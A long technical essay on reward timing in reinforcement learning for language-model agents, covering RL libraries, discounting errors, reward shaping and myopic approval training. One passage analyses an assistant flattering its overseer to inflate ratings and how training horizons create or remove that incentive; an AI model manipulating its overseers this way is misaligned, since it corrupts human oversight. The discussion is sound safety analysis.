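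Step-level scores are uncommon partly out of habit and partly because they can take a lot of compute. Hugging Face notes that checking a final answer takes one call that needs little compute, while scoring the intermediate steps can mean running another large model over 32,000 tokens of reasoning for each of eight answers. The surveyed libraries have no natural place for step-level scoring, but they might if it took less compute.

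Scores that arrive late are harder to handle. None of the three libraries' reward guides describes a way to attach a score to an answer after the update that used it. A programmer could make the reward function wait overnight, but this would stop the training run or at least delay the batch. The programmer could also store the answers, collect the replies and train on them later with importance sampling, or train a reward model on past emails and their replies to predict the outcome of a new email immediately. Reward models already predict human preferences in this way, so training does not have to wait for people to judge each answer.

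### Three meanings of "online"

Hugging Face's documentation calls GRPO an online algorithm because it learns from data that the model itself generates during training. All these libraries implement "online" training in this sense. The alternative is to learn from a fixed file of answers that another model, or an earlier version of the same one, wrote before training. Asynchronous training is slightly less online, since its samples come from the model as it was a few updates earlier.

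"Online feedback" can also mean *fresh judgements*, where a judge assesses the current model's answers during training. A reward model with fixed weights scores each new answer, but it doesn't quite provide fresh judgements, because the human opinions behind its scores are older and concern other answers, often from a weaker model. The libraries don't supply fresh judgements either, but a custom reward function could obtain them by sending every answer to a person. One of Ding's examples sends every answer to an outside chat model.

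The third meaning is *learning during deployment*, in which the released model learns from its users. The standard trainers in TRL, verl and OpenRLHF take their prompts from a dataset and have no way to receive users' reactions, although some companies have built systems that learn from the users of their own products.

Training can use fresh samples without using fresh judgements or learning from users. A typical GRPO run with a fixed reward model generates new samples but scores them with a model trained on old judgements, and no users are involved. If such a run beats training on stored answers, that is evidence that fresh samples help. It doesn't show that people must keep judging throughout training, and it has no bearing on whether a released model should learn from its users.

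None of this is "online" in the Gym paper's sense of an update at every step. PipelineRL comes closest, because its weights can change between two tokens of the same answer. But that update uses scores from other answers, which the model had already finished.

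## What frameworks for tool-using agents fix about reward

The email assistant makes requests, called *tool calls*, and a program outside the model has to carry out each one and return the result. A *turn* is one response from the model plus the results of any tool calls in it, and a *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. When a rollout has several turns, a judge can give a score at several points, as in Gym, and the developers of agent frameworks have chosen different ones.

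Kolavi, Tunstall and colleagues (2026), in *The ultimate guide to RL environments*, built the same environments in six frameworks for Hugging Face and asked, among other things, when the reward fires. They found four patterns:

- **External scoring.** SkyRL Gym (from the NovaSky group at Berkeley) and GEM (from Axon-RL) leave the scoring function entirely to the programmer.
- **A reward on every tool response.** The Open Reward Standard, or ORS, from General Reasoning, has a place for a score in the reply to each tool call.
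- **Verification after the episode.** NVIDIA's NeMo Gym makes a separate call, named `verify`, once the agent has finished.
- **A scoring object inside the environment.** OpenEnv, from Meta's PyTorch team, and Verifiers, from Prime Intellect, call this object a *rubric*.

The patterns mix up who owns the scoring code with when it runs. The guide calls GEM's scoring external, but GEM's `step` returns the same five values as Gymnasium's, including a reward, so a score can arrive at every step. The guide also says the rubric runs during `step` in both OpenEnv and Verifiers, but Prime Intellect's documentation says the reward functions in Verifiers evaluate whole rollouts, which makes its timing closer to NeMo Gym's than to OpenEnv's. The guide's companion code, a set of instructions for building ORS environments called *generate-ors-env* on skills.sh, contradicts the guide by describing OpenEnv's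 reward as external and post-hoc.

### The email under each pattern

Suppose each of the assistant's six actions is one tool call, and the friendly reply arrives after action 6. In GEM, the programmer would return 0 five times and then 1, as in Gymnasium, and would have the same trouble crediting action 2. In SkyRL Gym, the programmer can write any scoring rule but has to write all of it, so crediting action 2 is no easier.

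ORS handles the wait better because its reward is optional, as the package description from OpenReward shows. The email tool can return no score instead of a 0 that could be mistaken for a judgment. ORS also suits an overseer who approves actions on sight, because the server can return the 0.7 in the same message that confirms the email was sent. The friendly reply is harder to reward because an ORS server responds only to tool calls. It has to return the 1 with its response to a later call, such as the last chore or an inbox check that the programmer adds for this purpose. After responding to the agent's last call, the server can't send a score.

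NeMo Gym makes it easy to base the reward on the reply. Tools can change stored data during the rollout, and NVIDIA's *Resources Server* explains that the verifier can inspect that data afterwards. In this example, the verifier would find the reply in the inbox and return 1, a single number for all six actions. NVIDIA's *Multi-Reward Verification* describes how a programmer can report several components, such as correctness and format. However, these components divide the score by criterion, not by action, and trainers such as GRPO use the single overall number.

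A separate verification call also seems suited to waiting for a reply that comes the next morning, since no tool call is pending, but the wait would create practical problems. When NeMo Gym runs tasks in the Harbor format, a standard layout for agent tasks, it shuts down the *sandbox* (the isolated computer the agent worked on) only after the verifier has run, according to NVIDIA. An overnight wait would therefore keep a sandbox running for every unanswered email, and the trainer still couldn't use the rollout until the score arrived.

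### OpenEnv's rubrics

A basic OpenEnv rubric is a function that takes an action and the observation that followed it and returns a number. Programmers combine basic rubrics into larger ones. An example in Hugging Face's *Rubrics* scores code with a weight of 0.7 on the share of tests passed and 0.3 on style. Code that passes two of three tests and gets a style score of 1 receives 0.7 × 0.67 + 0.3 × 1, or about 0.77. A *gate* in front returns 0 if the code passes fewer than half the tests, so code that passes one of three gets 0 regardless of style. A *sequential* rubric runs its parts in order and stops at the first 0, so it can skip running a language-model judge on code that doesn't compile.

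None of this extends the evidence for a reward beyond one step. A basic rubric could grade the email's wording but not the reply, which isn't in the observation that follows action 2. A score of 0.0 from the language-model judge is also ambiguous, because the software records 0.0 by default when it can't find a number in the judge's answer, as well as when the judge gives a score of zero.

For outcomes that come later, OpenEnv has the *trajectory rubric*. Comments in its source code, which Hugging Face hosts, list the cases it is meant for, including games in which the quality of one player's move depends on the opponent's response. That is close to the situation of someone waiting for a reply. It works in three stages:

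1. At each step it stores the action and observation and returns a placeholder, 0 by default.
2. When the environment marks the episode as done, it scores the whole stored record and returns that score.
3. If the training code then calls a function named `compute_step_rewards`, it returns a list with one reward for each step.

The programmer writes the rule that produces the list. For the email, the rule could return 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, which writes the score back to action 2. Doing this in Gym required step numbers, messages in `info` and changes to the stored records, while OpenEnv has a named function for it.

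However, OpenEnv has no standard way to send the list to the trainer. Its environments usually run as servers, separate from the training program. The rubric stays on the server, and the message the server returns after each step has room for only one reward, as Hugging Face's *Core API* shows. To get the list, a programmer can run the environment inside the training program, where the rubric is directly accessible, or add a route for the list. Darktex's (2025) design proposal made the single reward on the observation the official value and exposed individual rubric scores only for logging.

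The trajectory rubric also computes no score until the environment marks the episode as done, and its record keeps growing in memory until then. An episode held open for a late reply would stay in this state until the reply came. Having the email tool wait for the reply isn't practical either, because tool calls through OpenEnv's standard tool interface time out after 30 seconds by default.

### Discounting twice

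OpenEnv includes a ready-made trajectory rubric that spreads the final score backwards with exponential discounting. With T steps numbered from 0, the entry for step t is

r_t = γ^(T−1−t) × final score

and γ is 0.99 by default. For the six-step email episode with γ = 0.9 and a final score of 1, the list is 0.59, 0.66, 0.73, 0.81, 0.9 and 1. These are the same numbers that ordinary training gives each action as its return. So although the code calls them rewards, the discounting and adding up has already happened.

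A trainer that treats them as rewards will do it again. The Hugging Face tutorial suggests feeding the list into "advantage estimation, return-to-go, or whatever your optimizer expects", and return-to-go is the sum of the current and later rewards. The results are quite different:

| | List used as it stands | Summed again with γ = 0.9 | Summed again with γ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 (calendar) | 0.59 | 3.54 | 4.69 |
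| Action 2 (email) | 0.66 | 3.28 | 4.10 |
| Action 6 (unrelated chore) | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Discounting should give the earliest action the least credit, but here that action gets the most. If every episode had six steps, this would mainly change how strongly training pushes on early actions compared with late ones. When episode lengths vary, it can change which behaviour training favours. Under correct discounting, the first action of a successful episode gets a return of 0.31 if the episode takes twelve steps and 0.59 if it takes six, so training favours finishing quickly. If the trainer sums the list with γ = 1, those returns become 7.18 and 4.69, and training favours taking longer.

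There is no sign that anyone has made this mistake, and the usual way of getting rewards, through the `step` function, avoids it. `step` returns a string of zeros and then the undiscounted final score, so a trainer can safely apply its own γ. The rubric's γ affects only the separate list.

The list also makes the trainer's settings a poor guide to the horizon. A trainer that used the list as its rewards would still give the email 0.66 even with γ = 0, as with the overseer who waits for the reply.

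### What reaches the trainer

Most of these differences disappear if the trainer keeps one number per rollout. In the examples in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*, a wrapper around the environment overwrites the stored reward after each tool call, and TRL's GRPO trainer reads only the last one. If an overseer approves the email at 0.7 and the chores then return 0, the trainer gets 0. If a trajectory rubric returns 1 after action 6, the trainer gets 1 and applies it to every token the model wrote. Nothing calls `compute_step_rewards`, so changing the rubric's γ from 0.99 to 0.5 would have no effect.

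ORS rewards go through a similar conversion in TRL. By default, TRL's connector keeps only the last reward that isn't blank as the score for the whole rollout, according to Hugging Face's *OpenReward Integration for Training LLMs with Environments*. If the chores leave their rewards blank, the email's 0.7 becomes the score for everything, chores included. If each chore has its own approval, only the last one counts. ORS was built around scoring every tool call, but this default turns those scores into a single outcome reward. The connector also keeps the full list of rewards, so a programmer can add them up or pick among them, but the result still applies to the whole rollout.

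The connector's documentation describes a more promising treatment of missing scores, in which GRPO leaves a rollout with no score out of the group average and gives it an advantage of zero. The trainer code described earlier counted a missing score as 0, so the treatment probably depends on the library version. Under the newer rule, if four versions of the email have gone out and two are still waiting for a reply, training doesn't penalize those two, but it also doesn't return to them when the replies arrive. Episodes longer than about 15 minutes also need a periodic signal to keep the connection open, which the connector doesn't yet send.

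### Who runs the loop, and where a step ends

In all six frameworks as Kolavi and colleagues tested them, the trainer gets a response from the model, carries out the tool calls and requests the next response, while the environment only responds to it. The trainer therefore controls how long an episode can last. In TRL, the episode ends when the model stops calling tools or the conversation reaches a token limit. Tool results count towards that limit, so a calendar tool that returns long listings can end the episode before the reply arrives.

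ORS and OpenEnv each have a single flag for the end of an episode, while GEM keeps Gymnasium's separate flags for a real ending and a time limit. GRPO doesn't estimate future rewards, so it can't make the bootstrapping error that led to the two flags. But a rollout that hits the limit is still scored on the last reward the wrapper stored. That reward is often 0, which makes the rollout look the same as a failed one. Hugging Face advises ORS users to return an explicit failure score if they want such rollouts to count as failures.

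Some systems let another program run the loop. In Atropos, which the guide left out for this reason, the environment runs the model and sends finished, scored batches to the trainer. Other systems, including version 1 of Verifiers, put the model inside a *harness*, an agent program such as Claude Code that manages files, retries failed calls and condenses the conversation when it gets too long. Prime Intellect describes a server between the harness and the model that records their exchange as it happens. A harness makes training more like real use, but Kolavi and colleagues warn that developers have to extract the training record from each harness separately.

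The choice of loop affects what counts as a step, and with it what γ means. Suppose the assistant writes 50 tokens for each chore and requests all four chores in a single response. With γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 at the end, the email's credit depends heavily on the unit:

| Unit of one step | Steps from the email to the reward | Credit for the email |
|---|---|---|
| Token | 200 | less than a billionth |
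| Tool call | 4 | 0.66 |
| Turn | 1 | 0.9 |
| Stretch between context resets, each trained as its own episode, with a reset after the email | the reward falls in another episode | 0 |

The last row matters for long tasks. When a harness condenses or clears the conversation, the model continues from a text that no longer contains everything it wrote, and the trainer must treat the text from before and after the change as one episode or as separate ones. Prime Intellect added support for truncated and branching rollouts to Verifiers in November 2025, according to its release notes. NeMo Gym verifies the work after each step of a multi-step task in the Harbor format and by default starts the next step in a fresh agent session, so a "step" there is a whole working session with its own verification result. If the trainer used each result only for the session that produced it, careful preparation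 in session 1 would get no credit for a success in session 2, even with γ at 1.

The sample code can also mislead readers about when learning happens. The loop in Hugging Face's *Concepts*, an introduction to OpenEnv, calls `learn(result.reward)` straight after every `step`, whereas Gym's original example left the update to the user. A newcomer might conclude from the OpenEnv loop that agents learn from each reward as it arrives, but Hugging Face's own trainer waits for a group of complete rollouts before updating.

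### Credit for each turn

Programmers using Verifiers can already give turns different amounts of credit by overriding a function to set a reward or an advantage for each turn. In June 2026 a contributor, zamal-db (2026), proposed building more of this into the library, so that the programmer would score each turn and the software would compute discounted returns from those scores and normalize them. The contributor argues that giving every turn the same signal makes credit assignment across steps "impossible".

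Here is how such a method could work on the email, with invented scores. In attempt A, the assistant checks the calendar (0.2), sends a good proposal (0.7) and does its chores (0). In attempt B, it skips the calendar (0), proposes a time that is already taken (0.3) and does the same chores (0). With γ = 0.9, the returns are:

- attempt A: 0.83, 0.7 and 0
- attempt B: 0.27, 0.3 and 0

If the software compares each turn with the same turn in the other attempt, the two emails get +0.2 and −0.2 and the chores get zero. If it compares only the total for each attempt, 0.9 for A and 0.3 for B, every turn in A gets +0.3 and every turn in B gets −0.3, including the chores.

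The comparison is less fair than it looks because, although both attempts start from the same prompt, by turn 2 one assistant knows which slots are free and the other doesn't. A poor email may result from a poor first turn, in which case training will partly penalize the wrong turn. Someone also has to score each turn. If the scores come from an overseer who hasn't seen the reply, the method assigns credit more finely but uses evidence from a shorter period.

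"Impossible" is too strong. A single score can separate good turns from bad ones over enough attempts, though slowly, as with the unrelated chore. The word could be loose phrasing in a software proposal, or a small example of someone mistaking a default for a limit of the method.

Hugging Face's own advice, by contrast, is to check the final state instead of the path. In its experiments with Wordle and Sudoku, scoring 1 for success and 0 for failure gave a cleaner signal than partial credit. Kolavi and colleagues write that dense rewards, given at every step, make training faster and more stable, while sparse ones are harder to game. These positions don't necessarily conflict, because partial credit in Hugging Face's TRL experiments still reached the trainer as one number per game. The experiments therefore tested a finer score, not an earlier one.

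### Two judgements in one guide

Kolavi and colleagues conclude that "Reward timing matters more than reward content". They also say of the six frameworks, "You won't miss anything fundamental by picking one over another", because the same environment can run in all of them. If timing matters and the frameworks time rewards differently, the choice of framework should matter too.

The two statements are consistent if the first is about what is easy to build and the second about what is possible. The guide's explanation of the first supports this reading because it is about convenience. It describes scoring each tool call as "clean" for step-by-step feedback but awkward when a reward makes sense only at the end, and verification after the episode as the reverse. The guide measures how many environments a server can run at once, up to 16,384, and how quickly the server responds, but it doesn't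 compare what the same model learns under different reward timings.

The claim that nothing fundamental is missing is based on experience with tasks such as Wordle, where the outcome is known as soon as the game ends and all six frameworks can report it. A task whose outcome depends on a reply the next morning would have been a harder test, because none of the six has a documented way to add a score to a rollout after the trainer has used it. The guide's selection also made the frameworks look more alike, because it left out Atropos partly for being incompatible with TRL's turn-by-turn tool calling.

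The timing of reward mattered a great deal in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, but it also changed what the judge knew, so the result doesn't show that timing matters more than content. Moving a scoring call from the last `step` to a `verify` call just after it changes nothing if the judge has the same information both times and the trainer spreads the score the same way.

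## Theory: which changes of reward timing matter

Theorists have proved that several changes to reward timing do not affect which behaviour earns the most. Their proofs compare *optimal policies*, those with the highest expected return. If two arrangements share an optimal policy, a perfect learner would eventually behave equally well under either, though a real one might take far longer under one of them. The proofs usually assume a *Markov decision process*, in which the next state and the reward depend only on the current state and action.

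### Moving rewards and adding new ones

At γ = 1, the return from the start of an episode is the sum of its rewards, so it does not depend on their order. The email assistant earns a total of 1 whether the reply's score arrives with action 6 or the software writes it back to action 2. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves more generally that rearranging rewards without changing any episode's total leaves the optimal policies unchanged.

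When γ is below 1, delaying rewards can change which action has the higher value. Suppose a quick email brings a reply worth 1 after one step, and a more careful email brings a reply worth 1.2 after four steps. With γ = 0.9, the quick email is worth 0.9 and the careful one 0.79. If the software holds both scores until the fourth step, the quick email's value drops to 0.66, below that of the careful one. The software can correct for this by multiplying a late score by 1/γ for each step of delay. A score of 1 that arrives four steps late becomes 1.52, which discounting over those four steps brings back to 1. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht (2003), in *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection*, base their results on the same idea, that a cost can be collected at a later stage if the discounting accounts for the delay.

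Even at γ = 1, the step at which a score is recorded can matter, because many algorithms credit an action only with the rewards that follow it. If the software recorded the reply's score one step too early, at action 1, the episode's total would still be 1, but such an algorithm would never credit the email. GRPO would be unaffected because it uses only the total.

Programmers also add extra rewards to guide a learner, which researchers call *shaping*. This can go wrong. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, a set of lecture slides, recalls an agent that learned to ride a bicycle in circles. It earned a reward for getting closer to its goal and lost nothing for moving away, so every lap paid. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a form of shaping that avoids the problem. The programmer gives each state s a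 number Φ(s), its *potential*, and adds to every step

γ·Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over two steps, the additions to the return are

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] = γ²Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₀)

The middle term cancels, as do all the intermediate terms over any number of steps. If the potential is 0 at the end of the episode, only −Φ(s₀) remains, and no action can change the starting state. The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* state this end-of-episode condition explicitly and trace a similar result to Evan Porteus in 1975. They add that Ng and colleagues proved a partial converse, that no other added reward is safe, but only under strong assumptions about how the environment behaves. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation* (2022) extends the work to the full set of transformations that preserve optimal policies.

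If the potential Φ is the best return available from each state, the learner no longer needs foresight. Suppose γ = 0.9 and the reply arrives after action 6. Φ is 0.656 just before the email, 0.729 after a good email, and 0 after a poor one. The good email's shaped reward is 0.9 × 0.729 − 0.656 = 0, and the poor email's is −0.656. The chores all get 0. A learner with γ = 0 could now find the best policy because the penalty for a poor email arrives immediately, but computing this Φ requires solving the original problem first.

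Wiewiora proves in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several algorithms, adding potential-based shaping rewards produces the same updates as adding Φ to the learner's initial estimates. Shaping therefore gives these algorithms no benefit that they couldn't get from good initial estimates.

RUDDER, proposed by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, moves the original reward instead of adding to it. A neural network learns to predict the episode's final score from the steps so far, and each action receives the change in the prediction as its reward. Suppose half the assistant's emails are good. The prediction starts at 0.5, rises to 1 after a good email and falls to 0 after a poor one. The good episode's rewards are 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 1. The poor episode's are 0.5, −0.5, 0, 0, 0 and 0, which add up to 0. The software has in effect assigned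 the reply's reward to the email without a programmer specifying which action earned it. However, RUDDER must learn from completed episodes, and the ideal redistribution changes as the policy does.

### Late observations and rewards with a memory

Observations, like rewards, can arrive late. If the assistant sees its inbox as it was four steps ago, the latest observation no longer determines what happens next, because the assistant has acted since. Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht show how to convert such a problem into an ordinary decision process with more states. *Delayed Homomorphic Reinforcement Learning for Environments with Delayed Feedback* (Lee, Kim and Han, 2026) uses a version in which the new state is the last observed state together with every action since. This preserves the optimal policy for an agent with delayed observations, but that agent may still do worse than one that sees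 the inbox as it is now.

Combining inbox states with actions enlarges the state space. With 10 possible inbox states, 5 possible actions and a delay of 4, there are 10 × 5⁴ = 6,250 combined states. Lee and colleagues merge combined states that imply the same beliefs about the present. In an environment without randomness, the agent can calculate the present state exactly, so at most 10 states remain after merging. If the environment is random, the merging is approximate and can reduce the return.

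Lee and colleagues and *Delayed Reinforcement Learning by Imitation* (2022) assume that the reward arrives with the delayed observation, so it cannot reveal anything about a state the agent has not yet seen. An assistant that saw its score immediately would know about the friendly reply before it appeared in the inbox. Delivery time is therefore harmless only if the agent cannot use the score to infer what it has not yet observed. This problem rarely arises in practice because most training software sends the score to the trainer and not to the model.

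Some rewards depend on history. For example, an email assistant should be rewarded for a reply only if it wrote first, and the current inbox may not show whether it did. A *reward machine* tracks this history with a small set of states, such as "nothing sent", "waiting" and "answered", and gives a reward of 1 only on the move from "waiting" to "answered". The learning algorithm in *Reward Machines* (2020) estimates values for each combination of environment state and machine state, which makes the reward Markovian again. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) extends the original machines, which can output only fixed numbers, to represent noisy rewards. A language model that reads the whole conversation already has the history it needs, unless a harness condenses the text and omits that the email was sent.

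### Turning approval into reward and back

Similar algebra connects short-sighted and far-sighted training. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. It satisfies

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × expected value of [highest Q* available in the next state]

An optimal policy for r picks an action with the highest Q* in every state. Suppose an overseer gives each action an approval equal to its Q*, and training uses these approvals as rewards with γ = 0. The best policy again picks an action with the highest Q*, so this myopic training has the same optimal policies as ordinary training on r.

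The conversion also works in reverse. Take any approval function M(s, a) and define a reward

r(s, a) = M(s, a) − γ × expected value of [highest M available in the next state]

Rearranging this gives the equation for Q* with M in place of Q*, so M is the Q* of this reward, provided that γ < 1 or episodes are sure to end. Suppose the overseer gives a good email an approval of 0.7 and a poor one 0.3, and the best next action after either email has an approval of 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the reward is 0.7 − 0.45 = 0.25 for the good email and 0.3 − 0.45 = −0.15 for the poor one. Ordinary training adds back the 0.45 for the next action and recovers the original approvals of 0.7 and 0.3.

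The equivalence requires perfect feedback, meaning that the overseer knows how every action will turn out if the agent acts optimally from then on, and perfect optimization, meaning that training finds the best action in every state. Even approvals drawn at random would be the Q* of some reward, though not a reward that anyone would write. The equivalence shows that the two kinds of training can express the same behaviour, but it gives no reason to think that people find approvals and rewards equally easy to get right.

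It also requires converting the approval scores along with γ. In most libraries γ is a single setting, so someone can change it from 0 to 1 without converting the scores. This changes the agent's goal to collecting as much approval as possible over the whole episode.

### Limited data, mistaken judges and judges the agent can influence

Real training uses limited data, so reward timing matters even when it leaves the optimal policy unchanged. Suppose good emails get a reply 70% of the time and poor ones 50%. If the trainer scores each email only by whether it gets a reply, it needs about 46 emails of each kind to estimate the difference with a standard error of 10 percentage points. If the score also includes four chores that each succeed or fail at random, the same precision takes about 246 emails of each kind, and with forty chores it takes about 2,000.

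Bootstrapping has a different difficulty, which is that a late reward affects the estimates for earlier states slowly. Say γ is 1, all estimates start at 0, and each update moves an estimate a tenth of the way towards its target. After the first episode with a reward of 1, the estimate for the last state is 0.1. After the second, the estimate for the state before it is 0.01, and after the fifth, the estimate for the state four steps before the last is 0.00001. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that the number of updates needed to correct such errors grows exponentially with the delay. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER was exponentially faster than a standard bootstrapping method. It also improved PPO's scores on Atari games, most clearly where rewards came late.

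An overseer's mistaken estimate can change which policy is best or leave it unchanged, depending on how the estimate is used. Suppose an overseer expects a pushy email to get a reply 80% of the time and a polite one 70%, but the true rates are 50% and 70%. Using the estimate as an approval with γ = 0 reinforces the pushy email. Using it as a potential with γ = 1 adds 0.8 to the pushy email's reward at first and subtracts 0.8 when the outcome arrives. The pushy email then averages 0.5 and the polite one 0.7, so the mistake slows learning without changing the best policy. This works only if the real outcome eventually reaches the trainer.

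Rewards have their own weakness, because small errors can add up. If a judge mistakenly gives a reward of 0.1 for each pointless reminder, then at γ = 1 twenty reminders earn 2, more than the reply itself. An approval of 0.1 does no such harm under myopic training, as long as some useful action has an approval of 0.5. It would also do no such harm if approvals were properly converted to rewards at γ = 1, because each reminder would then earn 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4. The protection comes from asking the judge to compare actions, and it remains when the horizon changes. However, the judge has to foresee consequences, which is often harder than recognizing them.

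All these results treat the scores as a fixed function of states and actions, but an agent may be able to influence the overseer who assigns them. Researchers have modelled such cases as corrupt-feedback decision processes. For example, suppose the assistant can use action 3 to flatter its overseer, who then rates everything 0.1 higher. If the trainer adds up approvals with γ = 1, action 3 gains an extra 0.3 from the three later actions. If γ = 0 and the overseer rates each action on seeing it, action 3 gains nothing from the higher ratings that follow. MONA's one-step horizon is meant to remove this incentive to influence later ratings. But if the overseer rates all six actions at the end of the episode, the flattery also adds 0.1 to action 3's own rating, so it is rewarded even with γ = 0. This would not happen if the overseer recorded each rating on seeing the action and only delivered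 it later.

### A discount applied in one place and not another

A *policy gradient* method works out which small change to the weights would raise the expected return fastest. In the textbook version with discounting, the push on action t (counting from 0) has the strength

γᵗ × (return from action t onwards)

Most software leaves out the first factor, the *outer discount*, but keeps the discount inside the return. Leaving out the outer discount is practical because, at γ = 0.99, it would shrink the push on action 500 to less than a hundredth of its strength, and the agent would learn very little about late situations.

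*Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (Nota and Thomas, 2019) shows that the update without the outer discount need not be the gradient of any function. The proof uses an episode with two choices, each controlled by its own weight, in which the agent earns 1 only if it chooses correctly both times. If the update were the gradient of a single function, the effect of weight 2 on the update to weight 1 would equal the effect of weight 1 on the update to weight 2. But the update to weight 1 contains a factor of γ and the update to weight 2 does not, so the two effects differ whenever γ is below 1. At γ = 1 they match, and the update is the ordinary undiscounted gradient.

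This can turn out badly. In a second example, a single weight controls the choice between A and B at every step, and γ is 0.

| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | +1 | −2 | +100 | 99 |
| Always B | −1 | +2 | −100 | −99 |

A is better on both the total and the discounted objective, which at γ = 0 counts only the first reward of the episode. But the update compares immediate rewards at every step. A's immediate reward is 2 higher than B's at step 1 and 4 lower at step 2, so training moves towards always choosing B, the worst policy by either measure. The two comparisons would not conflict if each step had its own weight, but neural networks routinely share weights between situations.

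Myopic training requires omitting the outer discount. If it were included, setting γ to 0 would train only the first action of each episode. People who describe the method as "setting γ to 0" are relying on a software convention that departs from the textbook objective.

The same convention affects another apparently harmless change, moving the discount into the reward. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) notes that this turns a discounted problem into an undiscounted one. If the environment gives a reward of 0.9⁵, or 0.59, for the reply after action 6 and the trainer uses γ = 1, the email gets a credit of 0.59. If the environment gives a reward of 1 and the trainer uses γ = 0.9, the email gets 0.66. The two credits differ by a factor of 0.9, which is exactly the outer discount, so the usual software computes different updates even though the objective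 is mathematically the same.

Nota and Thomas also reviewed the eight policy gradient algorithms in Stable Baselines, a popular library. All eight omit explicit outer discounting, and only one of the accompanying papers mentions it. Two papers make false claims about the gradient, and a third overstates a justification for the practice. This is the clearest documented case of a coding habit occurring alongside a mistaken description of the training objective, although it doesn't establish that the habit caused the mistake. A revision in October 2026 narrowed the conclusions, since the theorem does not directly cover complete algorithms such as PPO, which add further changes. The methods work well in practice, and Nota and Thomas call the reasons an open question. For language models, where γ is usually 1, the problem mostly disappears.

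### Where the discount and the single number come from

The discount can also vary from step to step, as in DeepMind's interface. In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) uses such a discount to mark subgoals as well as the end of an episode.

White's taxi example shows that the choice affects behaviour. A taxi picks up a passenger and drives to a destination, losing a point for most moves and slightly more for each turn. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi minimizes its turns on the way to the passenger, ends up facing the wrong way, and totals −8. With a discount of 0.1, turns after the pickup count slightly, so the taxi approaches from a better direction and totals −7.7. When White attached the 0 to being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, rather than to the act of picking up, the taxi stayed around the pickup point and never delivered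 anyone.

Gym's maintainers and DeepMind disagreed about whether the discount belongs to the task or to the learner. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) gives some support to DeepMind's view that it belongs to the task. The *reward hypothesis*, due to Richard Sutton, holds that every goal amounts to maximizing the expected sum of a single numerical reward. Bowling and colleagues prove that a reward and a transition-dependent discount can represent a set of preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy five axioms. The first four are standard in economics: the preferences must compare any two options, must not be circular, must not change when both options are mixed with the same third one, and must treat some mixture of the best and worst of any three ranked options as equal to the middle one. The fifth, which concerns time, requires that putting the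 same experience before two possible futures multiply the strength of the preference between them by a fixed factor, which is the discount for that experience. If the discount is 1, it doesn't matter which of the two futures the experience delays. The discount therefore follows from what the designer wants. Even so, when the designer and the agent are separate, Bowling and colleagues multiply the discount into the reward to keep the standard interface.

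Some goals violate the axioms, such as arranging as many meetings as possible while annoying at most one recipient in twenty on average. Whether a bold email is acceptable then depends on how often the assistant sends bold emails elsewhere, which breaks the mixing rule. Abel and colleagues add that the first axiom rules out values that cannot be compared, such as happiness and justice, and that the mixing rule excludes some attitudes to risk. They want researchers to notice these restrictions but don't ask them to give up on reward.

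Other failures come only from a lack of memory. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that some tasks have no suitable reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose an assistant should sign two emails in the same style, either formal or informal. Under such a reward, if both consistent policies are optimal, then both styles must be optimal for each email, so policies that mix the styles are optimal too. A judge who reads both emails before scoring can give a higher score when the styles match. According to Bowling and colleagues, the first four axioms are enough if the reward may depend on the whole history, so a single score for a finished episode can express goals that separate scores for each step cannot.

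### Harmless and harmful conventions

In theory, these conventions leave the best policy unchanged:

- numbering a reward by the action before it or by its time of arrival
- delivering a score later in the same episode, if γ is 1 and the agent cannot use the score as a clue
- adding potential-based rewards, if the potential is 0 at the end
- using approvals instead of rewards, if someone converts the scores as well as γ

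These can change what an agent learns:

- holding scores until the end of the episode when γ is below 1
- changing γ, or the length of a step, without adjusting the scores
- treating a time limit or a subgoal as the end of the task
- changing what the judge knows, or who has influenced the judge, by the time of scoring
- leaving out the outer discount when γ is below 1 and situations share weights

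## Experiments that changed the interface and measured the result

Theory can identify which timing changes might alter what an agent learns, but not how large the effects are in practice. Several research groups have each changed one software convention, retrained their agents and compared the results. These comparisons can show that a convention causes errors or hides a question from its users. They can't show that a convention misled a wider debate, because they measure agents rather than researchers' beliefs. The experiments on time limits come closest to showing this, because they account for much of a published finding about learning algorithms.

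### Time limits

Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2017), in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, studied the effect of confusing a time limit with a real ending, when Gym still used one flag for both. They proposed showing the agent how much time remains in tasks with a real deadline, and bootstrapping at the limit in tasks without one.

"Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning" tested two remedies, showing the agent the remaining time and bootstrapping at the time limit, in a small grid with goals worth 50 and 20 in opposite corners. Each move gave a reward of -1, staying put gave 0, and episodes lasted at most three steps. The standard agent always headed for the nearer goal, even when it couldn't arrive in time. The agent that saw the remaining time stayed put in those cases. The agent that bootstrapped at the limit headed for the more valuable goal, as if the episode would continue.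 All three used the same learning algorithm, rewards and discount factor.

The standard agent erred because it averaged over final and non-final steps. In cells away from the goals, one step in three was the last of the episode, and the other two bootstrapped from the next cell's value. Value from the goals therefore spread to cells from which the agent could not reach them in time.

Pardo and colleagues then trained PPO on 19 simulated control tasks from Gym, with and without the remaining time as an input. The extra input improved scores on several tasks, most clearly at γ = 1, where standard PPO often became unstable. In one task, a one-legged robot, Hopper, had 300 steps to travel as far as possible. With the time input, it learned to throw itself forward just before time ran out, when falling could no longer lower its score. Without that input and at γ = 1, it learned to stand still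 and collect the bonus for staying upright.

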